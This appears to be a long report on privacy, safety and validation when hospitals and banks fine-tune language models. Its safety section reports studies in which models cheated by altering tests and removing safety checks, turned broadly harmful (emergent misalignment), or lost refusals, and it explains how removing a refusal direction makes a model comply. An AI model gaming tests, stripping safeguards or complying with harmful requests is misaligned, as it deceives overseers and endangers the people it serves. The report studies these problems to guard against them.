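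The loss of accuracy from differential privacy varies greatly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained small language models to find abnormalities in chest X-ray reports and measured their F1 score, which combines the share of the model's findings that are correct with the share of real abnormalities it finds. With LoRA, differential privacy at ε = 10 lowered F1 only from 0.90 to 0.89, though full fine-tuning without differential privacy reached about 0.96. But as the table shows, ε = 10 guarantees almost no privacy.

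*How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (Dufour and Duncan, 2025) tests a harder task, choosing among 50 diagnosis codes for hospital discharge summaries. F1 was 0.52 without differential privacy, while the best private models scored 0.33 at ε = 6 and 0.26 at ε = 2. The best method at ε = 6 also needed at least 38 hours of training instead of 3.

That is a lot of accuracy to lose for protection against a weak attack. Dufour and Duncan's membership test had an AUROC of only 0.57 against the ordinary LoRA model and about 0.50 against the private ones, whatever the value of ε. In practice, differential privacy can protect far better than it formally guarantees. The guarantee has to cover the most unusual record and the best-informed outsider, whereas the test averages over thousands of ordinary records and could miss a few that are badly exposed.

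Limiting the effect of each record also makes it harder to learn from the few patients with a rare disease, and Dufour and Duncan's private models generally did worse on less common codes. The strength of the guarantee also depends on whether training protects each report or each patient. The patients in Woollie's data had about 11 reports each. If training protected each report at ε = 1, the guarantee for a patient with 11 reports would be only ε = 11, which allows that patient's data to change the probability of a given training result by a factor of up to about 60,000. A hospital can avoid this by combining each patient's reports into one record, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did.

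Differential privacy is easiest to justify when a hospital plans to release the model's weights. For an internal model that only sorts scan reports, limiting access will usually reduce accuracy less than differential privacy would.

### Federated learning and limits on access

In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends only the changed weights to a coordinator. The coordinator averages them, usually giving more influence to hospitals with more records, and sends the result back for another round of training. The centres in the Cancer AI Alliance take this general approach.

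Federated learning avoids creating one large store of records that a thief could copy, but the combined model can still memorise a record. The weight changes that a hospital sends can also reveal something about its data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest combining federated learning with differential privacy, which would address both problems but make the model less accurate. The hospitals would also have to agree on labels and keep compatible systems running for every round of training.

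Limiting access is simpler. The cancer centre's model can return only "progression" or "no progression", without probabilities, which makes Ilić and colleagues' test impossible through the ordinary interface. The centre can also restrict who may query the model and log their queries. These limits don't help if somebody copies the weights, so the centre should guard the weights as carefully as the patient files. Memorial Sloan Kettering's legal agreement for the versions of Woollie trained on its patients' reports is a weaker safeguard, because it relies on recipients to obey it.

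### When does European law treat a model as anonymous?

If a model's weights contain personal data, the GDPR applies to storing, using and sharing the model, not just to training it. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) gives no single answer on whether models trained on personal data are anonymous. Under the opinion, such a model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it, even by accident, by querying the model.

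Regulators must consider every means that the institution or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including direct access to the weights. They may accept less testing for a model that only employees can reach than for a public one. The institution has to document its tests. Resisting known attacks doesn't show that a model would resist others. Ronaghi and colleagues' model would almost certainly fail. A model that was trained on de-identified reports and can return only one of two labels has a much better chance of passing, though its weights would still need testing.

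The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) apply the Court of Justice's 2025 ruling on coded data, so whether data count as personal can depend on who holds them. But a company that processes data on a hospital's behalf must treat them as personal if the hospital can identify the patients. By the same reasoning, moving a model to a supplier's computers would not make it anonymous. The consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

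Courts have considered in copyright cases whether a model's weights contain its training data. In a 2025 case against OpenAI, a Munich court accepted that song lyrics were embedded in the weights and that people could retrieve them, as Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* explains. In July 2026, a German court ruled against the music generator Suno and treated memorised songs in a model as copies in themselves, though the judgment is not final, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026). Britain's High Court took the opposite view of an image model's weights in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, as The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports. These rulings don't settle the data protection question, but the German ones make it harder to argue that weights are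 only statistics.

A hospital that takes over another hospital's model should also check how the first one trained it. If the weights contain personal data, regulators will consider whether the second hospital checked that the training was lawful. If the developer trained the model unlawfully but then made it truly anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it. Few hospitals could prove that a model is anonymous, so it is safer for them to treat the weights as patient data from the start.

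### When a patient or client withdraws

The dependable way to remove a person's records is still to fine-tune the base model again without them. LoRA can make this quick enough for a hospital to collect withdrawal requests and retrain every month. Dufour and Duncan's ordinary LoRA model took three hours to train on about 45,000 discharge summaries. The hospital would also have to test each new version, which might take longer than the training. Removing one patient's records from Lang1 could mean repeating its whole month of pretraining.

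A hospital can divide its patients into groups, train a separate LoRA adapter on each group's records, and combine the adapters' answers. If a patient later withdraws their records, the hospital has to retrain only one adapter, though each adapter learns from fewer examples.

Fine-tuning a model on new material doesn't reliably erase the records it learned from earlier. Li and colleagues compared the passages that Meditron, a medical model, reproduced from its pretraining text before and after further fine-tuning. Between 50 and 87 per cent of the memorised passages were common to both versions, depending on the text and the length of the prompt.

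Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of chosen records from a trained model without repeating the training. Szep and colleagues tested a method that makes particular words less likely by training the model on an altered version of its own predictions. When they sampled many answers to each prompt, this method and another based on preferred answers reduced leaks considerably more than differential privacy did.

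However, Szep and colleagues trained the model to suppress one set of names and then measured leaks of a different set. The experiment therefore shows that unlearning can make a model less likely to produce names in general, but not that it removes a particular patient's record. The model might retain the diagnosis even after it stops producing the name. The surest check is to compare the model with one trained without the record, which requires the retraining that unlearning was meant to avoid.

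Unlearning may still be useful until the next scheduled retraining. The institution also has to replace every copy of the old weights, including backups and any it has shared. It can't replace weights that strangers have downloaded, so patients need to know before training whether the hospital intends to release the model.

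## Does fine-tuning weaken a model's safety behaviour?

The companies that make base models usually train them to refuse harmful requests and to answer honestly. This safety training adjusts the model's weights, and fine-tuning changes the same weights. A hospital that fine-tunes a model can therefore weaken its refusals without meaning to, much as catastrophic forgetting can weaken its French or arithmetic.

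In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that models refused fewer harmful requests after training on a few harmless examples of an assistant that always accepts instructions. Even training on ordinary sets of instructions and answers could have this effect.

How much refusals matter depends on the model's job. A model that can output only "progression" or "no progression" can't give harmful instructions, but an assistant that answers questions in its own words could tell hospital staff how to steal morphine from a ward, or bank staff how to split up payments to avoid reporting rules.

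### Training on ordinary medical and financial data

In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions with no harmful content. Afterwards, the model refused only 62 to 67 per cent of the harmful requests in three standard tests. In another of their experiments, the same model complied with about 7 per cent of harmful requests before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on school mathematics problems or general instructions weakened refusals about as much as MedQA did, so the medical content doesn't seem to be the cause.

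*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) found much less damage in smaller models. Paramkusham fine-tuned three models with 1 to 2.6 billion weights on medical, legal or financial data and gave them 200 harmful requests. TinyLlama complied with every request before any fine-tuning, so its compliance could not rise. In the other two, harmful compliance rose by 3.3 percentage points on average. The largest rise was in Gemma 2 2B, from 1.5 to 11.8 per cent after medical training.

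Paramkusham also used TruthfulQA, a test of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. Gemma's score fell from 0.53 to 0.46 after medical training and to 0.48 after financial training. Llama 3.2 1B's score rose from 0.43 to 0.46 after legal or financial training, but fell to 0.41 after medical training.

The first version of Paramkusham's paper wrongly reported that a Llama model complied with 70 per cent of harmful requests after legal training. The scoring program looked for phrases such as "I can't", typed with a straight apostrophe, and counted any answer without such a phrase as compliance. The model often used curly apostrophes, so the program missed many of its refusals. The corrected figure was 10.2 per cent, compared with 8.5 before training. The corrected program still counts rambling or irrelevant answers as compliance, so these figures may be slightly too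 high.

It is unclear why the two studies' results differ so much. Both trained on MedQA, and their Llama models started with similar rates of harmful compliance. But the studies used different model sizes, training settings and harmful requests.

In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) tested medical models that other developers had published. They put each model in charge of a simulated hospital robot and gave it 270 harmful instructions, such as giving one patient the medication labelled for another. Seven of the 14 medical models violated medical ethics less often than their general counterparts. On average, the medical models did so 3.4 percentage points less often, a difference that could easily be chance. Both UltraMedical models were safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3 and OpenBioLLM were less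 safe. MedGemma was less safe at 4 billion weights and safer at 27 billion.

The choice of base model probably affects safety more than the medical training does. Across the 72 models that Nakao and Takemoto tested, the median open-weight model broke medical ethics on 73 per cent of the instructions, compared with 24 per cent for the median closed model. Newer and larger open-weight models did better than older and smaller ones. A hospital training on its own computers must start from an open-weight model, so it may begin with weaker safety behaviour than that of a closed model it could rent.

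### Emergent misalignment

A model that has lost some of its refusals does harm mainly when somebody asks it to. Emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples, can show up even in answers to innocent questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

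*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether bad advice has the same effect. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and personal finance. For each question, it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer and gave every copy 44 test questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

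Wang and colleagues found that training on wrong answers made models broadly harmful in every field they tested, while training on correct answers did not. When they asked a model trained on wrong car maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers could also produce misalignment.

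Training on subtly wrong advice had a slightly greater effect than training on obviously wrong advice. The scoring may partly explain this, because models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers, which Wang and colleagues counted as incoherent rather than harmful. Even an equal effect would be a problem for a hospital, since a reviewer will quickly spot advice never to see a doctor but may miss a plausible wrong dose.

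Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and it became more active in all the misaligned models. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced harmful answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

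This suggests an explanation that starts with pretraining, when a model learns to predict text by all sorts of people, including villains. When the model is later fine-tuned on bad advice, strengthening whatever it uses to predict a villain's words makes that advice more probable, which reduces the training loss. The same change also makes a villain's other words more probable, including threats and criminal schemes.

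### How much bad data does it take?

Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions, always using 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared once 25 per cent of the health answers were subtly wrong, or once 75 per cent of the code examples were insecure. With 5 per cent incorrect answers, the models scored zero on the misalignment test, but the toxic persona feature was already more active than before.

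The share of bad examples seems to matter more than the number. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used some of the same data to train a smaller open-weight model. Training it on about 295 pieces of bad advice and nothing else caused roughly as much misalignment as training it on the full set of 5,900. Wang and colleagues' 5 per cent mixture had about as many wrong answers (300), but also 5,700 correct ones.

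Some bad examples also do more damage than others. Paulo and colleagues' model gave misaligned answers 45 per cent of the time after training on the full set of bad career advice. Removing a random fifth of the data made almost no difference. Removing the fifth that their method identified as most influential lowered the rate to about 40 per cent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55. The most influential examples varied from one base model to another, so a hospital couldn't fully rely on a list drawn up for a different model.

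Mixing ordinary conversation into the training data can suppress emergent misalignment, even when half the data is bad. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained two open-weight models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, each mixed in equal parts with ordinary chat. Only one of the six resulting models, a Qwen3-8B model trained on the financial advice, showed emergent misalignment.

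### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

Wang and colleagues also found that emergent misalignment is easy to reverse, at least on their test. They took the GPT-4o copy trained on insecure code and trained it further on secure code, and fewer than 200 examples reduced misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent. Training it on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5 per cent, but that model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

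Later work casts doubt on both diluting harmful training data and repairing the model afterwards. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, but when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

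The effect was stronger with insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation, and it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time, even when 90 per cent of the mixture was insecure code. But when they asked the same questions and told the model to format its answers as Python code, 22.3 per cent of the answers were misaligned with only 20 per cent insecure code in the mixture. Training on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code didn't fully remove the problem either.

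In these experiments, the models seem to have learned to behave badly only where the text resembles the bad examples. This is a bigger problem for an institution than for the maker of a general chatbot, because most of an institutional model's input resembles its training data. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on its discharge notes and then tests it with everyday questions, the test could miss misalignment that appears whenever a doctor uses the discharge template.

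### How likely is this with real records?

Hospital records and the labels that institutions buy or write contain errors, but few of these errors are meant to mislead. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o wrote wrong answers on request, and every answer was wrong in the datasets with no correct answers mixed in. Mistakes in real records are scattered among far more correct entries.

Wang and colleagues also trained models on real human errors, including poor answers to mathematics questions and insecure code from public software projects. Models that still wrote coherently gave misaligned answers less than 1 per cent of the time. Rates were higher only in models whose answers were garbled, and harmless human-written data had nearly as large an effect as faulty data. One model trained on ordinary Python code advised a user with a trespassing neighbour to put up a sign and, if that failed,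 to urinate on the lawn every morning.

The toxic persona feature was not very active in these models, so this is probably a different problem from emergent misalignment. It may arise because the human-written text differs in style from the model's own writing. Models trained on a version that GPT-4o had lightly reworded gave fewer garbled and misaligned answers. A hospital that trains a chat assistant on doctors' prose should watch for such answers, even if the prose is accurate.

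This is reassuring for a model trained on scan reports and radiologists' labels, though Wang and colleagues did not test medical records or client files. Other kinds of institutional data are riskier. A bank's old investment advice may have served the bank at the client's expense, which would make it more like the risky financial advice that made Qwen3-8B misaligned. Machine-written answers that no specialist has checked could repeat the same mistake hundreds of times. Someone could also plant bad examples, and subtly wrong advice might well get past a filter that looks for offensive text.

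Reinforcement learning carries its own risk if the scoring has a loophole. Wang and colleagues studied two models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by altering the tests that checked their code. Both scored zero for broad misalignment, but they were more likely than honest versions to answer confidently when a question required a tool they didn't have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal. A hospital that uses another language model to score its model's answers should look for similar shortcuts, such as answers that cite a guideline the model was never given.

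For most institutions, emergent misalignment is less likely than an ordinary loss of refusals, and it is a less immediate danger than bad advice on the subject the model was trained on. Paulo and colleagues' model gave bad advice about careers, the subject of its training, around 95 per cent of the time, roughly twice its rate of misaligned answers on the broader test. Checking the training answers protects against both bad advice and emergent misalignment.

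### Adding safety examples

The simplest remedy is to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data, but this can make the model less safe. Paramkusham added conversations from a public dataset that Anthropic had collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. Harmful compliance then rose by a further 9.6 percentage points on average across the two models that had safety training, and by 45 points in Gemma's medical version.

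Most of the added conversations were helpful answers rather than refusals, so they probably taught the model to comply. Gemma's harmful compliance rose from 1.5 to 24.5 per cent when Paramkusham trained it on these conversations alone. An institution should therefore read its safety examples before using them and choose ones in which the assistant refuses. The examples should include requests from the institution's own field, such as one to backdate a consent form.

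Paramkusham also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO). It changed almost nothing, because the model barely learned to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. A longer run or better preference pairs might have worked.

### Protecting refusals during training

Other remedies act on the model's internal activity. At each layer, a language model represents the text it has read as a long list of numbers. Researchers can find a "refusal direction" by averaging these numbers over many harmful prompts and over many harmless ones, then subtracting one average from the other. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that removing this direction from a model's weights makes the model comply with harmful requests.

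Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's method, RefusalGuard, protects a small group of such directions. It leaves the base model's weights fixed and trains small edits to the numbers at certain layers. The quantity that training tries to reduce is

L = L_task + λ × average of ‖P(h′ − h)‖²

L_task is the ordinary loss on the medical questions. h is the list of numbers before an edit, and h′ is the list afterwards. P keeps only the part of the change that lies along the refusal directions, and the double bars with the square measure its size. Changes that affect refusal are penalised, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The model can still learn freely in every other direction.

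After training on MedQA with this penalty, Llama 3.1 8B refused about 95 to 96 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 62 to 67 per cent after ordinary LoRA. Its accuracy on the medical questions was 77.5 per cent, compared with 79.2 per cent after ordinary LoRA. A separate experiment changed only λ. With no penalty, harmful compliance was 41 per cent and the score for useful work was 0.781. At λ = 0.1, harmful compliance fell to 12 per cent and the score to 0.772. At λ = 0.5, they were 7 per cent and 0.749.

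On these tests, the method made the model much safer with only a small loss of accuracy. It needs access to the model's internal activity, so a hospital could use it with an open-weight model but not through a supplier's ordinary fine-tuning service.

### Restoring refusals afterwards

A hospital that has already fine-tuned its model may be able to restore the refusals without training again. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, take the refusal direction from the original model and add it to the fine-tuned model's weights:

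W′ = W + α r rᵀW̃

W is one of the fine-tuned model's matrices and W′ is the repaired version. r is the refusal direction, written as a column of numbers, and rᵀ is the same column written as a row. W̃ is the part of W that is most active on harmful prompts, and α sets the strength of the repair. Harmful prompts usually produce a strong signal through W̃, which pushes the model towards refusing, while harmless prompts should produce a weak signal that hardly changes the model's answer.

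Chhabra and colleagues tested the repair on published medical, legal and financial versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 2. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests from its own field.

| Fine-tuned model | Before repair (%) | After repair (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.8 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 2, medical | 20.0 | 5.4 |
| Llama 2, medical | 28.8 | 11.6 |
| Llama 2, law | 17.0 | 6.5 |
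| Llama 2, finance | 8.5 | 7.1 |

The medical models' scores on medical questions did not change. The financial Gemma, which improved most, lost 1.3 percentage points on a finance test and 5 points on a general reading test. Its refusal rate on a set of 1,000 harmless instructions also rose by 1.3 percentage points.

The repair doesn't stop a determined attacker. One automated attack still succeeded against the repaired financial Llama 47 per cent of the time, down from 62 per cent before the repair. Chhabra and colleagues adjusted the strength of the repair for each model, so a hospital would have to do the same and check the result on requests it hadn't used for the adjustment.

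A written safety reminder requires far fewer resources but does little to reduce violations. Nakao and Takemoto told the 17 least safe models in their study to be responsible and avoid harmful content. The average violation rate fell only from 90.1 to 84.6 per cent. The reminder also made the small version of MedGemma refuse 96 per cent of harmless instructions.

### Repeating the safety tests

Because these effects vary so much, an institution should run the same safety tests on the base model and on every version it fine-tunes. The tests should include harmful requests from its field, harmless requests that the model should accept, and questions formatted like the training data. Someone should also read a sample of the answers. Doing so would probably have exposed Paramkusham's apostrophe problem quickly.

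A model needs new safety tests each time it is retrained, even on the same data. Paramkusham trained Gemma three times on the same mixture of financial data and safety conversations, changing only the random starting settings. The three versions complied with 2, 15 and 69.5 per cent of harmful requests.

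## How should the model be tested before and during use?

Safety tests show whether fine-tuning has made a model more prone to harmful behaviour. The institution also has to find out whether the model does its job, and a high score on old records doesn't prove that it does. Testing usually starts with cheap tests on stored data and ends with checks that continue as long as the model is in use.

| Test | How it works | Errors it can catch |
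|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | The model labels stored records from new patients and later dates | Memorised patients, reliance on habits that have since changed |
| External validation | The model labels records from another institution | Reliance on one institution's wording, equipment or patients |
| Silent trial | The model runs on live records, but staff don't see its output | Late or missing data, unusual cases, too many false alarms |
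| Supervised trial | Staff use and check the output, and researchers compare outcomes with and without it | Accurate output that doesn't help, or that staff trust too much |
| Monitoring | The institution keeps comparing the output with what happens | Gradual decline and sudden changes |

### Splitting the records by patient and by date

All of a patient's records should go in either the training set or the test set, because having patients in both may have raised Woollie's score at Memorial Sloan Kettering.

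The test records should also be later than the training records, as they were for Lang1. NYU Langone had measured the difference this makes using a version of its earlier model, NYUTron, that predicts from a discharge note whether the patient will return within 30 days. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports an AUROC of 84.1 per cent on random notes from the training period and 80.2 per cent on notes from the next seven months. All the other models tested in the paper also did worse on the later notes.

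### One model in four hospitals

A model's average score across hospitals can hide one where it fails. In *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned NYUTron's pretrained weights on 161,773 admission notes from four hospitals in the same system, again to predict readmission within 30 days. They tested the model on new patients from July to December 2021. They then fine-tuned a separate copy on each hospital's notes alone.

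| Hospital | Its training notes | AUROC, shared model (%) | AUROC, hospital's own model (%) | Relative change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,275 | 74.6 | 74.0 | −0.87 |
| 2 | 51,545 | 73.0 | 73.2 | +0.25 |
| 3 | 4,502 | 69.9 | 71.6 | +2.39 |
| 4 | 3,451 | 51.2 | 57.2 | +11.74 |

Rahman and colleagues report gains of 0.25 to 11.74 per cent from local fine-tuning, but this range leaves out the small loss at the largest hospital. These are relative changes, and the gains in percentage points range from 0.2 to 6.0. The biggest gain was at Hospital 4, where the model went from no better than guessing to slightly better, which is still too poor to use.

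Local fine-tuning improved calibration more (how closely predicted risks match actual rates). If a model gives 100 patients a 30 per cent risk, about 30 of them should return. At Hospital 3, the average gap between predicted and actual rates fell from 27 percentage points to 8. Calibration matters when staff act on the predicted risk itself, for example by phoning everyone above 30 per cent.

Testing on a random split would have hidden the failure at Hospital 4, where the shared model scored 70.9 per cent on random notes from the training period. Rahman and colleagues also added similar notes from the other hospitals to Hospital 4's training data. This raised its score on the random notes to 74.8 per cent but lowered its score on the later patients to 50.0 per cent, so a team that tested only on the random notes would have chosen the method that did worse on later patients.

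A shortage of notes explains only part of the variation. The model scored almost 19 points higher at Hospital 3 than at Hospital 4, although Hospital 3 had only about 1,000 more notes. When the researchers trained on equal numbers of notes from the two largest hospitals, the model still did better at Hospital 1 than at the other.

The shared model also did worse for older and sicker patients. Its AUROC was 80.8 per cent for patients aged 18 to 35 but 64.8 per cent for those over 60, who accounted for about half the notes. It fell from 74.8 per cent for patients with the least chronic illness to 58.1 per cent for those with the most. It was 65.2 per cent for patients with government insurance and 76.4 per cent for those with private insurance. Age may explain part of this difference, because government insurance includes Medicare, which mainly covers people over 65.

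Some of this decline comes from how the AUROC is calculated. A model that used only age would get credit for ranking an 85-year-old above a 25-year-old, but it would do little better than guessing among 85-year-olds. The overall score can therefore exaggerate how well a model separates patients doctors find hard to tell apart. A hospital should calculate the score for each group before deciding where to use the model.

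### Testing at another institution

Later studies broadly support local fine-tuning, though the benefit varies widely. *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* (Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues, 2026) tested four small medical language models on notes from a cancer hospital in Lahore, Pakistan. The models had to mark each medical problem, test and treatment. After fine-tuning on American notes, they had F1 scores of 0.84–0.87 on other American notes but only 0.58–0.71 on the Lahore notes. Fine-tuning on notes from Lahore instead raised the Lahore scores to 0.78–0.83 but lowered the American scores to 0.42–0.62.

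GPT-3.5, a general model, scored 0.91 on 200 notes from Lahore without any fine-tuning. The sample is small and all the models in the study are old, but the result is a good reason to include a general model in any external test.

Local labels also helped a newer prediction model. In *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026), fine-tuning on 31,239 local visits raised the model's score at a second institution by 0.077, to 0.861. But Lang1 gained almost nothing from a Boston hospital's own labels. NYUTron's results on Boston records suggest how many labels a new hospital needs. Its AUROC was 57.2 per cent after fine-tuning on 1,000 labelled records, 65.6 per cent after 10,000 and 67.0 per cent after all 42,180.

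*MedSlice* (Davis, Sounack and colleagues, 2025) is a recent example of a test at a second institution. Davis and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to find two sections of a doctor's note, the patient's recent history and the assessment and plan. They used 487 notes from a breast cancer centre, and training took one hour on one processor. The model's F1 score was 0.92 on notes from two other cancer centres at the same institution, compared with about 0.79 for GPT-4o. It fell to 0.85 on 50 notes from UCSF, where Woollie's score had also fallen. Davis and colleagues tested only their best model at UCSF, so its lead over GPT-4o might be smaller there.

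A model can score lower at a second site mainly because reports there are written differently. *Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild* (2026) describes a model that writes reports on recordings of brain activity. At a second site, its overlap with the exact wording of the real reports fell from 0.56 to 0.36, but a measure of similar meaning fell only from 0.87 to 0.80. The model still matched most of the reports' content, but not their style. A hospital might accept the difference in style or fix it with a template.

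### When the disease is rarer

The same model can be much less useful at a new site because of distribution shift, which is a difference between the cases it was trained on and the cases it is used on.

Suppose the cancer centre's model catches 90 per cent of progressing cancers (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90 per cent of patients without one (its specificity). At the centre, 40 per cent of patients have a progressing cancer. A follow-up clinic then adopts the model, but only 4 per cent of its patients have a progressing cancer.

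| Per 1,000 patients | Cancer centre | Follow-up clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 400 | 40 |
| Correct positive results | 360 | 36 |
| False alarms | 60 | 96 |
| Positive results that are right | 86% | 27% |

In general, the share of positive results that are right is

sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p))

where s is the sensitivity, c is the specificity and p is the share of patients with the disease. The AUROC doesn't depend on p, so it gives no warning of this problem.

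The model's probabilities need correcting too. If only the frequency of the disease has changed, the clinic can convert each probability to odds and multiply by the clinic's odds of disease divided by the centre's. The odds are 4/96 at the clinic and 40/60 at the centre, so the multiplier is 1/16. A probability of 80 per cent is odds of 4 to 1, which become 1 to 4, or 20 per cent. The cases will probably differ as well. The clinic may see smaller and earlier changes, which would lower the sensitivity, so it should measure the error rates on its own reports.

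### Running the model in silence

In a silent trial, the model processes real records as they arrive, but nobody treating the patients sees the output. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* notes that live data reflect the real mix of cases and workflow, which stored training data may not. For example, a test result archived beside a patient's admission note may have arrived two days after it.

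NYU Langone ran NYUTron this way from January to April 2022. Of 29,286 discharges, 3,271 were followed by a readmission within 30 days, and NYUTron had flagged 2,692 of these, or 82 per cent. Its AUROC was 78.7 per cent, slightly below its score on later stored notes.

NYUTron also raised many false alarms. Only 20.6 per cent of the patients it flagged came back, so it must have flagged about 13,000 patients, or 45 per cent of everyone discharged. Six doctors reviewed 100 of the returns it had correctly flagged and judged 27 of them preventable. At that rate, only five or six of every 100 flagged patients had a preventable return.

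NYUTron had looked much better in an earlier comparison with doctors. On 20 stored cases, it caught 9 of the 11 patients who returned and wrongly flagged one of the 9 who didn't. The typical doctor had the same rate of false alarms but caught only half the returns. In the silent trial, NYUTron flagged about 40 per cent of the patients who didn't return. The two tests may have used different cutoffs, but 20 cases were far too few to predict the workload.

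Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, ran a silent trial of a model that predicts how long heart patients will stay. The trial covered 1,052 admissions over six months, according to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals test and oversee AI, cites work that found no formal guidance for such trials. A hospital should therefore decide in advance how long the trial will last, what score the model must reach and how many false alarms staff can handle.

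### Does the model improve outcomes?

An accurate prediction helps a patient only if somebody can act on it. *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge* (Po, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that ranking patients by risk doesn't identify who will benefit from a given kind of help. The patient at highest risk may be dying and certain to return, while a patient at moderate risk may need only a phone call about new tablets to avoid readmission.

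In a supervised trial, the hospital randomly chooses which patients' predictions the staff will see, and the staff check each prediction before acting on it. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* recommends comparing clinicians with and without the model on changed decisions, time spent, extra investigations and serious errors. Jiang and colleagues say NYUTron's real test must be a randomised trial.

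Such trials have to be large. In NYUTron's silent trial, about 11.2 per cent of patients returned, and by the doctors' estimate about 22 per cent of those returns were both flagged and preventable. If staff prevented half of these, the return rate would fall to about 9.9 per cent. A trial would need nearly 10,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. NYU Langone discharges enough patients to reach that number within months, but a small hospital would need partners.

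### Why tests on past markets mislead

Splitting the data by date works for a credit model that a bank trains from scratch on its own payment data. It can fail when a fund fine-tunes a language model to predict share prices from news. The fund might fine-tune on news from 2019 and test on news from 2020, but if the base model's developer trained it on text up to 2023, its training data already included what happened next. Its predictions may then rely partly on information that no trader had at the time. Researchers call this look-ahead bias.

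In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) measured the memory of past share-price moves in Llama 3.3 70B, whose training data end in December 2023. They gave the model a company's name and a date, without any news, and asked whether the share price went up or down that day, with "unknown" as a third option. In July 2020, Kodak announced a large government loan, and its shares rose by as much as 318 per cent the next day. Given only Kodak's name and that date, the model put the probability of "up" at about 0.9999.

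Gao and colleagues define the strength of the memory as

L = P(up) + P(down)

It averaged about 0.88 for 2020, a year of heavy market coverage. For dates in 2024, which fall after the training data ends, it stayed below 0.0001 in all 7,806 queries.

They then tested whether these memories affect forecasts made from headlines:

r = β₁s + β₂L + β₃(L × s) + error

Here r is the next day's return and s is the model's reading of the headline: 1 for good news, 0 for neutral and −1 for bad. If β₃ is positive, the readings predict returns better where the model has memorised more. β₃ was positive for headlines up to 2023, and an increase of one standard deviation in L strengthened the link between reading and return by about a third.

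Gao and colleagues take the effect's disappearance in 2024 as confirmation, but L hardly varied that year, so the test had little chance of detecting an effect. The days a model remembers best may also be the days when headlines move prices most. The Kodak result is stronger evidence that the model has these memories than the regression is of how much they inflate its forecasts.

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared five published trading systems before and after the training cut-off of GPT-4o, which all five used. The market rose by about 13 per cent in both periods, but the systems' total returns were 50 to 72 per cent lower in the later one. The developers may also have tuned the systems to older markets, so GPT-4o's memory of its training data may not explain the whole drop.

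Fine-tuning can also expose a model to the outcomes it will be tested on. Li and colleagues trained two small models on share data from 2020 to 2022 and tested them on the first half of 2022, which was part of the training period. Accuracy rose from 52 to 72 per cent for one model and from 55 to 77 per cent for the other. On unseen data, accuracy fell by about a fifth.

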